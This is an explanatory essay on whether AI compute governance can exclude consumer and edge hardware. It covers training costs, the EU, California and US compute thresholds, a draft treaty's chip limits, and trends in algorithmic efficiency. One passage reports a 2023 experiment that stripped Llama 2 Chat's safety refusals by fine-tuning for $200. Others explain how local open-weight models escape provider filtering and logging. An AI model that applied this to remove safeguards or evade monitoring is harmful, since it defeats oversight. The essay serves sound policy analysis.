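# Whether AI governance can exclude consumer and edge hardware

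## How AI models are trained, run and monitored

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to observe, allocate or restrict the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already block the export of certain chips, pay for researchers' computing time, and have asked companies to report very large AI projects. Most of these measures concern data centers, the buildings where companies run thousands of AI chips. They leave out consumer hardware, meaning the computers and chips that individuals buy, from phones to gaming cards and high-end desktops. They usually also leave out edge hardware, the small computing modules that run AI inside cameras, vehicles and drones.

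The usual reason for excluding consumer and edge hardware is that nobody can build a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability available at the time) on a home computer. But because of how these models work, running one that somebody else has already built is much less demanding than building it.

### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer's computers give the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measure how far its prediction was from the right answer, and adjust the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the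 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, which takes less computation, fits the model to its purpose. Developers reward the answers that people prefer, and the model learns to refuse some requests.

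Training produces a file containing a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let users send requests, which makes it a hosted model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

Inference is running a finished model to produce output. The weights no longer change. To write an answer, the computer passes the user's text through the weights to get one word or piece of a word (a "token"), adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

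Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating the car's speed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. For the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, it uses a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, of which a training run might achieve 30%. On those figures, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would need about 39 days.

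Generating a single answer takes some hundreds or thousands of passes through the weights, compared with trillions in training, where each pass also involves computing corrections. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Companies still need data centers for inference because they have so many users. A popular service answers millions of people, and the computation it uses for inference can in time exceed what it used for training by several orders of magnitude. Someone who runs a model at home has to handle only their own requests.

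A few dozen data-center chips is still not a laptop, of course. Whether a given model fits on one machine depends mostly on memory:

- Memory capacity is the amount of data that a machine can hold where its processor can reach it quickly. For the model to run at a useful speed, the weights should fit inside it.
- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from that memory to the processor. Since the machine reads through the weights again for every token, bandwidth often decides how fast the words appear.

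Developers and hobbyists have ways to make a model fit on consumer hardware. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, much like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student gains part of the teacher's ability. Reasoning models, however, need more computation for each request because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. On a personal machine, that mostly means a longer wait.

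### One request by two routes

A network administrator might ask a model to write a program that finds every computer with outdated software on a network, for routine maintenance, but an intruder could request the same program to pick a target. The wording alone does not show which of them is asking, so it matters who else can see the request and what they know about the person who sent it.

If the person first sends the request to a hosted model, the text they type passes through their device's operating system to a browser or an app. The company behind the operating system could in principle build it to read that text or refuse to open the app, though ordinary systems do not judge what people type. If the person uses an app, it probably came from an app store. The store's staff could have rejected the app and can still withdraw it, but the request does not pass through the store. If the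 person uses a browser, no app store is involved.

Next the text reaches the model provider, which has most of the control. The provider knows which account sent the request. It can filter the incoming text, rely on the model's training to make it refuse, and filter the answer before the person sees it. It can also keep a log. If an account asks for a string of suspicious programs over a week, the provider's staff can review the pattern and close the account. They can also change the filters for every user at once, because all requests go through the same servers.

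The provider, in turn, often rents its machines from a cloud company, though some companies, such as Google, are both. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud company has its customer's billing details and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from large-scale inference, and to estimate how much computing each consumed. To learn what the computation is about, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code or data.

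So the cloud company in this example deals with the model provider and cannot see the person typing. It can cut off the provider's account, and Heim and colleagues rate this power as highly feasible and already in wide use. But it cannot single out one objectionable model, let alone one request, without looking inside the provider's workloads.

The chip seller is furthest from the request. It knows which company bought the chips and how many, and it could have refused the sale. After delivery, the chips work without the seller's involvement unless the manufacturer has built in some means of remote control.

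Now the same person sends the same request to an open-weight model on a laptop. This is local inference, in which the user controls the hardware and no hosted service is involved. The person already has the weights, probably downloaded from a model hub, a website that distributes them. The hub's operators could have recorded the download or declined to host the model, but the person could instead have copied the weights from a friend's disk. The person also needed a program to run the weights. On a phone, it would normally come through an app store, but on most laptops the owner can install it directly from the developer's website.

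From then on the laptop needs no connection. The model's developer receives none of the user's text and has no account to close. Inputs and outputs are not filtered or logged unless the user sets this up. The weights still carry the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the person who holds the weights can train them further. No cloud company is involved, and the chip seller's involvement ended when the laptop was sold, perhaps years before and through a shop.

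That leaves the operating system, which loads the file of weights into memory and gives the program time on the processor. It is therefore technically well placed to detect that a model is running, and even to read the request. But a graphics chip under heavy load looks much the same whether it is running a model or a game, and a laptop's owner can often replace the operating system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and a government cannot reverse a release.

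Open-weight models can also run in the cloud. A person whose laptop can't run a model can rent a chip from a cloud company and run the same downloaded model there. The developer still sees nothing, but the cloud company has the customer's account and payment details. It would have little reason to look closely. Heim and colleagues aim their proposals at customers who use computing on the scale of frontier development, and intend to spare individuals and small firms.

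### What makes hardware governable

Data, algorithms and finished model weights can be copied over the internet at almost no cost, but chips cannot. Sastry and colleagues start from this difference and name four properties that make computing hardware a good place for a government to intervene.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a large power connection. An inspector can find such a site, and satellite images will often show it, though a determined owner might hide one underground at extra cost.

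Computing power is excludable. Only one user can use a chip's capacity at a time, and whoever physically holds the chip can shut everyone else out, by unplugging it if necessary.

Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so they can write rules with specific numbers that inspectors can check.

A few firms dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, so a rule that binds them affects nearly everyone further down the supply chain. In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips that year.

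Sastry and colleagues rate computing hardware "high" on all four. A trained model gets a "low" for detectability and another for quantifiability.

They then set out three uses for these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and deploying advanced AI. A government might require cloud companies to report unusually large training runs and verify who their biggest customers are (a know-your-customer, or KYC, rule like those that banks follow), or several governments might keep a common register of AI chips. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets computing power and for what. This ranges from public funding for academic computing to the much more drastic step of deliberately slowing AI progress. The third is enforcement, which means preventing or responding to rule violations. A cloud company could withdraw service from a developer who skipped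 a required safety audit. More speculatively, a chip could carry a digital license that a regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop when the license runs out. Many of these ideas are sketches, and the 19 co-authors say they disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

One argument for governing hardware at the training stage is that rules on the use of models are not enough on their own. A single copy needs so little computing power that it can run on a laptop, as in the example above, so a regulator would struggle to find all the copies. The argument therefore favours also acting earlier, while the model is still being trained in a large data centre.

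Their account, however, is about "AI chips", by which they mean high-end chips for data centers. They estimate that these made up less than 1% of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The four properties apply poorly to other chips. A laptop running a model gives no outward sign of it. The person who can deny others access to the laptop is its user, who may be the person a rule is meant to exclude. Anyone can look up a laptop's specifications, and manufacturers know how many they sell, but the total does not reveal which machines run a model or what the model does. Only the concentration of manufacturing still applies to some extent, because few factories can make advanced chips of any sort, but the chips for consumer devices end up with a vast number of owners.

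Sastry and colleagues accept this, and advise governments to exclude consumer-scale computing from most such rules. They also accept that hardware rules will work less well against small deployments, especially where the weights are public. Can rules that depend on these four properties exclude hardware that mostly lacks them, even though that hardware can run a finished model?

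## What AI rules leave out when they exclude consumer hardware

"Excluding" consumer hardware from AI rules can mean three different things:

- No control on sale or ownership: anyone can buy the machine, keep it and resell it without a licence or an entry in a register.
- No monitoring of use: nobody else checks what the machine computes, whether through inspections, software or the chip itself.
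- No legal duty on the user: the person who runs a model does not have to report it, limit it or avoid any particular use of it.

A rule can include one of these exclusions without the others. Export controls restrict sales (though the American ones exempt many consumer chips), but they do not usually involve monitoring what an ordinary buyer computes. A government could also monitor computers without limiting their sale or use, for example by requiring operating-system companies to count the machines that run a certain model. A law can also forbid an act on any computer without anyone monitoring the computer, as fraud laws already do.

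Most people who run a model at home currently have all three freedoms, but the AI laws in force mostly allow them these freedoms without mentioning hardware.

### Laws that count training computation

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, already apply, according to the European Commission. The Act puts duties mainly on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, for money or free of charge, and a deployer as one who uses an AI system under their own authority.

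Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026), a model does so if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Regulators presume this when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exceed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

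None of this depends on where people run the finished model. A model above the threshold keeps its classification under the Act even if its provider publishes the weights and every copy runs on a home computer that no rule covers. Shrinking the model may not change its classification either. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider of a distilled or quantized version must count the original model's training computation as well as the computation used to shrink it. If the original was legally a general-purpose model, the smaller version is therefore one too.

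Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as amended in 2026, exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not on the hardware. A hobbyist who rents eight H100s for a private project is exempt, but an accountant who sorts clients' files with a small model on a laptop is not, and has whatever duties the Act places on deployers of that system.

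The EU has since placed a new duty on users, again without controlling hardware. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, bans certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Providers may not market a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers may not use any AI system to produce it, even a lawful one whose safeguards they have bypassed. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

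From then on, a photo studio that made such images on an offline laptop would break the law just as if it had used a website, even though nobody monitors the laptop or controlled its sale. Someone who made them at home for private reasons seems to fall outside this ban, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use, but other laws, such as national criminal law, might still apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a higher threshold and no duties for ordinary users. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-4, one H100 would need more than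 10,000 years for that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the main duties: developers have to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and there are mechanisms for reporting critical safety incidents and protections for whistleblowers. (At least one other state, Montana, has gone further in protecting users, with a "right to compute" law that limits government restrictions on private computing.)

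California's legislators left open whether models below the threshold will stay safe. In the law's findings, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be needed. Models behind the frontier are largely the ones that people can run at home.

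The United States had a federal rule of this type from 30 October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it on taking office. The order contained the first compute threshold in use, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any cluster of connected computers that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

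That last figure corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, far more than any private collection. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous with much less training. Sixteen H100s could reach it in about eight months at the speed assumed earlier. That takes more than a home computer, but a well-funded university laboratory could do it.

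*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents it as an advantage that a threshold lets regulators concentrate on a few developers without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers, who can't afford to train models above it. The article also recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, since training computation is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be.

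These laws exclude consumer hardware mostly as a by-product of legislators' decisions about which developers to regulate. Someone with a gaming graphics card was never likely to be one of those developers. Legislators did not have to decide whether running a finished model at home is safe, or even what a consumer device is.

### A draft treaty with a limit on hardware

Anyone who wants to control the chips themselves has to answer that last question. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would control chips on a very large scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

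A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make cheating difficult, the coalition would also control groups of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. A group exceeds this limit if its combined speed is above 15,824 trillion FLOP per second or its combined memory is above 1,280 GB. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

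The owner of a larger group of chips would have to register it and also keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The owner could still use them remotely for permitted work.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because an unmonitored group of that size would be a slow way to break the ban. On fairly optimistic assumptions, it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also considered price, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. Another reason was the difficulty of enforcement, because groups of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under the draft's timetable for registering chips, a single H100 would never have to be registered.

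According to the draft, nobody would cross the limit by having a few old games consoles. That is surely right, but the number of newer machines it would take depends on their specifications, and the draft has no figures for consumer machines. The counts below assume a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory and a speed of 419 trillion FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's RTX 5090, and a small AI desktop with 128 GB and 125 trillion FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's DGX Spark. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers, as in the draft.

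| Limit | Gaming cards needed to exceed it | 128 GB desktops needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (15,824 trillion FLOP per second) | 38 | 127 |
| Memory (1,280 GB) | 41 | 11 |

The speed figures are less certain than the memory figures. The gaming card runs at about half the speed when it adds up results at higher precision, and using that speed would raise the count from 38 cards to 76. Many 128 GB desktops are also slower than assumed here, so more than 127 might be needed to reach the capacity limit. The memory counts follow directly from dividing 1,280 by 32 or 128 and adding one machine, because the draft covers only groups above the limit.

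The two limits are close together for the gaming cards but far apart for the desktops, which combine a large memory with modest speed. Eleven of the desktops exceed the memory limit with less than a tenth of the computing capacity of 16 H100s. Since chips in the same place count as a group, a design studio with 11 such desktops might own a controlled cluster, and so might an internet café with 38 of the fastest gaming computers. This is uncertain partly because the draft's term is "accelerator memory", which may or may not include the unified memory that a desktop's processor and graphics unit share. Scher and colleagues also leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a still unwritten annex.

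The memory limit was meant to prevent people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small groups of chips. It was not meant to restrict inference and would do little to restrict it. A group of machines with exactly 1,280 GB of memory could remain unmonitored, and that is enough to hold about 2.5 trillion weights at 4 bits each.

Personal machines below the limit would still face some controls. People inside the coalition could buy one without a licence, but governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three of the gaming cards above would exceed. The draft would also require authorisation and tracking for sales to countries outside the coalition of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That includes many non-AI chips, such as the processors in ordinary modern phones and laptops. This requirement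 would apply only to sales, with no monitoring of how the chips are used.

Users would have legal duties too. The draft's ban on large training runs and its restrictions on AI research would apply to everyone in a member country, whatever hardware they used. A hobbyist with one gaming card could hardly break the training ban by accident, but could break the research rules by working on a prohibited training method.

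Even so, Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, they write, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and say that in any case it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient instead. They would even consider restricting research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if it threatened the coalition's ability to verify compliance.

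This spares the owners of home computers, but only by putting a heavy burden on researchers. It also depends on stopping large-scale training in time. Scher and colleagues expect people to keep using models whose weights are already public, and think governments can realistically prevent only further large-scale training. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also need to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

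### The argument for exclusion

One can reject this treaty and still agree with its treatment of home computers. The laws and proposals above suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Models dangerous enough to govern need more training computation than consumer hardware can supply.
2. A legal test can separate consumer hardware from the hardware that governments need to control.
3. What consumer hardware can run adds no serious risk.
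4. Any remaining risk is better met by means other than control of personal devices.

The laws that regulate models by training FLOP depend most on premise 1. If it is true, a government that watches the large data centers has a good chance of learning about a dangerous model during training. But someone could accept the premise and still worry about what happens after a developer publishes the weights.

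Premise 2 matters only when a government regulates hardware directly. SB 53 doesn't depend on it, since a training run involves the same total computation whichever chips perform it. Export controls and chip registers do. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they measure total capacity instead. The case of the 11 desktops suggests that setting a capacity limit is also difficult. A memory limit low enough to stop distributed training may cover ordinary office equipment, while a higher one would exempt more hardware.

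Premise 3 is about added risk, so testing it means comparing what a person can do with a local model to what they could have done without it, including the chance that somebody would have stopped them. It isn't enough to show that local models are worse than frontier models, or that criminals use them. If a model on a laptop helps somebody write a fraudulent email that a hosted model would also have written, it has added little risk. But a local model that is weaker than the best hosted one can still add risk, because the hosted provider might have refused the request or closed the account.

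Premise 4 can support the conclusion even if premise 3 is false. Local models might cause real harm, but monitoring personal devices might still be a poor remedy, perhaps because users could easily remove the monitoring software, or because it would expose millions of innocent people's private files. Other measures, such as limits on publishing weights or better defences against attacks, might prevent more harm with fewer drawbacks. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for leaving home computers alone, and both support premise 4. Better technology might one day overcome the practical reason by making such monitoring workable, but the moral objection would remain.

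The argument is seriously weakened only if both of these premises are false, meaning that models on personal machines add serious risk and no other measure handles it better. But even if all four premises are true, they support only the freedom to own a machine and use it unobserved. They don't justify exempting its user from legal duties, because a government can forbid a harmful act without controlling the device used to commit it.

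## The argument that dangerous models can only be trained in data centers

The researchers who recommend excluding consumer hardware from regulation rely on the first premise, that such hardware can't supply enough computation to train a dangerous model, but they also want to protect people from regulators. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government that monitors computing could learn a great deal about private lives, that trade secrets could leak from its records, and that control over computing power could help those in power entrench themselves. They recommend the exclusion partly because these dangers are worst if the rules apply to every computer.

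They think a government would lose little by this. In early 2024 they estimated that renting enough cloud computing for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million. Their own figures suggest this estimate was low. At $5.60 an hour per H100 and 30% of the chip's top speed, $100 million pays for a run the size of GPT-4's, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than $500 million. Hobbyists and university laboratories could not afford either sum.

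Sastry and colleagues write that hardware rules work best when a capability takes a lot of computation, when that computation is expensive, and when it has to take place in a large data center. They think long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions.

Heim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cloud companies. They want these companies to protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what large customers say they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. The companies would verify customers' claims largely from billing and technical data they already have. A customer who trains a large model rents many chips for a long time, sends heavy traffic between the servers, and keeps the chips under a steady load, whereas the load usually varies when a customer runs a finished model for the public. Customers could disguise the pattern only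 by wasting computing, which is expensive when a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

The scheme depends on cloud companies controlling customers' access to chips, so it doesn't cover people who use their own machines. Heim and colleagues write that it will work best against risks from large-scale training and deployment, "rather than all AI-related risks", and that governments should add other measures. *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states more explicitly that people can often train and run less demanding models on widely available hardware, which makes cloud companies less able to oversee them.

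So the proponents already concede that some models escape. Whether those include dangerous ones depends on how much training a home computer can do.

### How long one gaming card would take

Suppose a gaming card sustains 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) FLOP per second. Running continuously for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, it would perform roughly 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 years.

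The table applies the same rate to other runs. The figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that appears in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Former US reporting threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 32 years |
| European threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,200 years |
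| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 years |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 years |
| Californian threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years |
| Five times the Californian threshold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 158,000 years |

The assumed speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is fair for a gaming card. The top card in the earlier comparison with the draft treaty is rated at 419 trillion FLOP per second, or about half that at higher precision. No training run keeps a chip at its rated speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. At the 30% of rated speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, the card would sustain 126 trillion FLOP per second, or 63 trillion at higher precision. The assumed speed falls between the two. The card would need about 2,500 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the faster speed and 5,000 at the slower one. Even at its full 419 trillion, it would need more than 750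 years.

The calculation also overstates what the card can do, because it leaves out memory. During training, a computer has to store each weight along with its corrections and other running values. A model of GPT-4's size would need far more than 32 GB.

The premise is true by a very wide margin for someone who wants to train a frontier model from scratch on one card. Even if the card were ten times faster than assumed, reaching the European threshold would take more than three centuries. Pooling cards does not fully solve the problem either, although Rahman finds through modelling that large training runs across many smaller sites are possible at higher cost.

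### Smaller models and altered ones

The first row of the table, a run of 10²³ FLOP, is less reassuring. One card would take 32 years to finish it, but 100 cards would take a little under four months, plus any time lost exchanging data. Those 100 cards would draw tens of kilowatts, which is more than most homes can supply, but a small company or a university department could run them using hardware that shops sell to gamers.

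Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Its training took less than 10²³ FLOP, about two orders of magnitude below GPT-4's, yet it outperformed people at its task. A specialised biology model with high-quality data needs less compute because it doesn't also have to learn unrelated subjects such as law, French and programming.

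AlphaFold 2 shows that a model can become highly capable in one part of biology with far less training computation than a general chatbot needs. It is a research tool, though, and its success doesn't show that a harmful biological model would need as little. A developer would also need suitable data and people who know how to use it. Whether such a model would help anyone do harm depends on laboratory work as well as software.

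The separate, lower threshold for biological models in the revoked American executive order makes sense in principle but would be hard to enforce. Heim and colleagues say that researchers still need to find a way for a cloud company to tell that a customer is training on biological sequences without looking at the customer's data. If developers train on their own cards, there is no cloud company for the government to ask. Lowering the threshold for every kind of model would avoid the need to identify biological data, but it would burden many developers of harmless models.

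Fine-tuning is a larger exception. A developer continues training a finished model on a small set of examples, which needs much less computation than training it from scratch. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. Training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the gaming card more than 200 years. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, the length of several dozen novels, needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 80 minutes. In practice the work would take an afternoon or a weekend, and the owner would probably adjust only a small share of the weights to save memory. Even Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban fine-tuning only above 10²³ FLOP, about 200,000 times as much as this example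 needs.

Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Using $200 and a single graphics processor, they removed the safety behaviour Meta had trained into the model. Afterwards it complied with the vast majority of requests for harmful information.

This experiment is easy to over-read because the researchers only taught the model to stop refusing requests, which is much easier than teaching it something it doesn't know. Removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge of chemistry that it lacked before. But refusal is one of the few protections that remain when someone runs the weights on their own laptop. If it costs $200 to remove, the people who most need to be refused can get a model that complies with their requests.

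Fine-tuning also shows that the premise is ambiguous. A dangerous model may well need 10²⁵ FLOP of training in total, but the person who makes it dangerous may do only the last tiny fraction of that training, because the original developer has already done the rest.

### How quickly the requirement falls

The amount of computation needed to train a model with a given ability will fall as researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and ways of selecting data. None of the times above account for this.

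*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. No single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, can compare models from distant years, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues therefore placed about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale, somewhat like the rating system in chess. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores well when its capability is well above the difficulty. They then compared capability with training computation and attributed any improvement that the extra computation did not explain to better software.

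Other estimates vary a good deal. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study of image recognition in which the computation required halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a factor of 3 a year for AI in general. Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, comparing the computation that successive models used to reach the same capability. They got results from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but consider the method unreliable because it rests on few data.

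Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because part of a distilled model's ability comes from its teacher's training. That is reasonable for measuring progress in software, but it probably makes catching up look harder than it is for a small developer, who would readily distill someone else's large model.

The choice of rate makes a big difference over a few years. The table shows what it would take to match GPT-4 in October 2026, about three and a half years after its release in March 2023, if each rate had held throughout. The times again assume 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each card and no losses between cards.

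| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed for GPT-4's level | One card | 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 135 years | 16 months |
| 6 times | 4 × 10²² | 12 years | 6 weeks |
| 10 times | 6 × 10²¹ | 2 years | 1 week |

These figures are extrapolations, and the lower rows are somewhat doubtful. Researchers measured the rates mostly on models that companies trained in data centers, and the savings may not carry over fully to much smaller runs. A model can also match GPT-4 on benchmarks while containing less knowledge about the world, particularly if its developer trained it with the benchmarks in mind. But even at the slowest rate in the table, GPT-4's level is in theory within reach of 100 gaming cards, which would have needed 63 years to train such a model in 2023.

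### Wider access and a moving frontier

Each year, more people can train a model of any given ability. Pilz and colleagues explain why this trend alone does not make hardware rules obsolete.

They describe training in two steps. Money buys a number of operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of hardware. Those operations then produce a certain performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. If *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ the hardware step and *f*ₐ the algorithmic step, the performance is:

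*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both steps improve with time, and the improvement has two effects. If performance stays the same, the investment needed to reach it falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the investment stays the same, on the other hand, the performance rises. This is the performance effect, and it benefits the developer with a billion dollars as well as the one with a thousand. (They adapted the distinction from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of training data.)

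The largest developers normally reach a new capability first, and by the time smaller developers reach it, the largest have advanced further. The largest developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their discoveries secret, so the gap can widen even while old capabilities become cheap. Hardware improvements alone would close the gap very slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. At that pace, it would take about 23 years before the price of one gaming card could buy enough computing power to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a year.

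Governments can therefore expect the most capable models to keep coming from a few companies with enormous data centers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of these companies helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They include the qualification because a dangerous capability remains dangerous after better models come out. Suppose a model is good enough at finding software flaws to let an amateur break into a hospital's network. Five years later, a model with the same skill will be just as useful to the amateur, even if the best models are far more skilled, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

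The leading models could help with those defences, for example by finding and repairing the flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend that society use the more powerful, governable hardware to prepare, because they expect many capabilities, including risky ones, to become available on hardware that no rule controls. Whether this works will vary by field. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field where attackers may have so large an advantage that a better model does not protect defenders.

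The argument would also be weaker if useful performance had a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending a billion dollars on them would hardly improve them. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, the leaders' advantage stops growing and everyone else eventually catches up.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) is more pessimistic about rules based on computing power. It names five developments that threaten such rules, including small models, decentralised processes and open weights, and argues that together they are making AI less visible to regulators and harder to control. The point about small models is a fair objection to the premise that dangerous models can only be trained in data centers. Open weights pose a different problem, because they let people use the result of a huge training run without repeating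 it.

### How much of the premise survives

The premise is almost entirely true if "dangerous enough to govern" means at the frontier. A single gaming card would need thousands of years to complete a frontier training run, and that time is increasing. Ignoring home computers is therefore unlikely to cause a government that watches large data centers to miss the training of the world's most capable general model.

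If "dangerous" means above some fixed level of ability, the premise that dangerous models can only be trained in data centers is true only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after about three years, 100 gaming cards running for a year could train a model with a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP. If it falls sixfold each year, that point comes after about two years. A single card running for a year could do the same after roughly seven years at the threefold rate, or four and a half at the sixfold rate. Specialised models may already be trainable on consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues suggest that hardware rules may therefore influence when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, more than whether it does.

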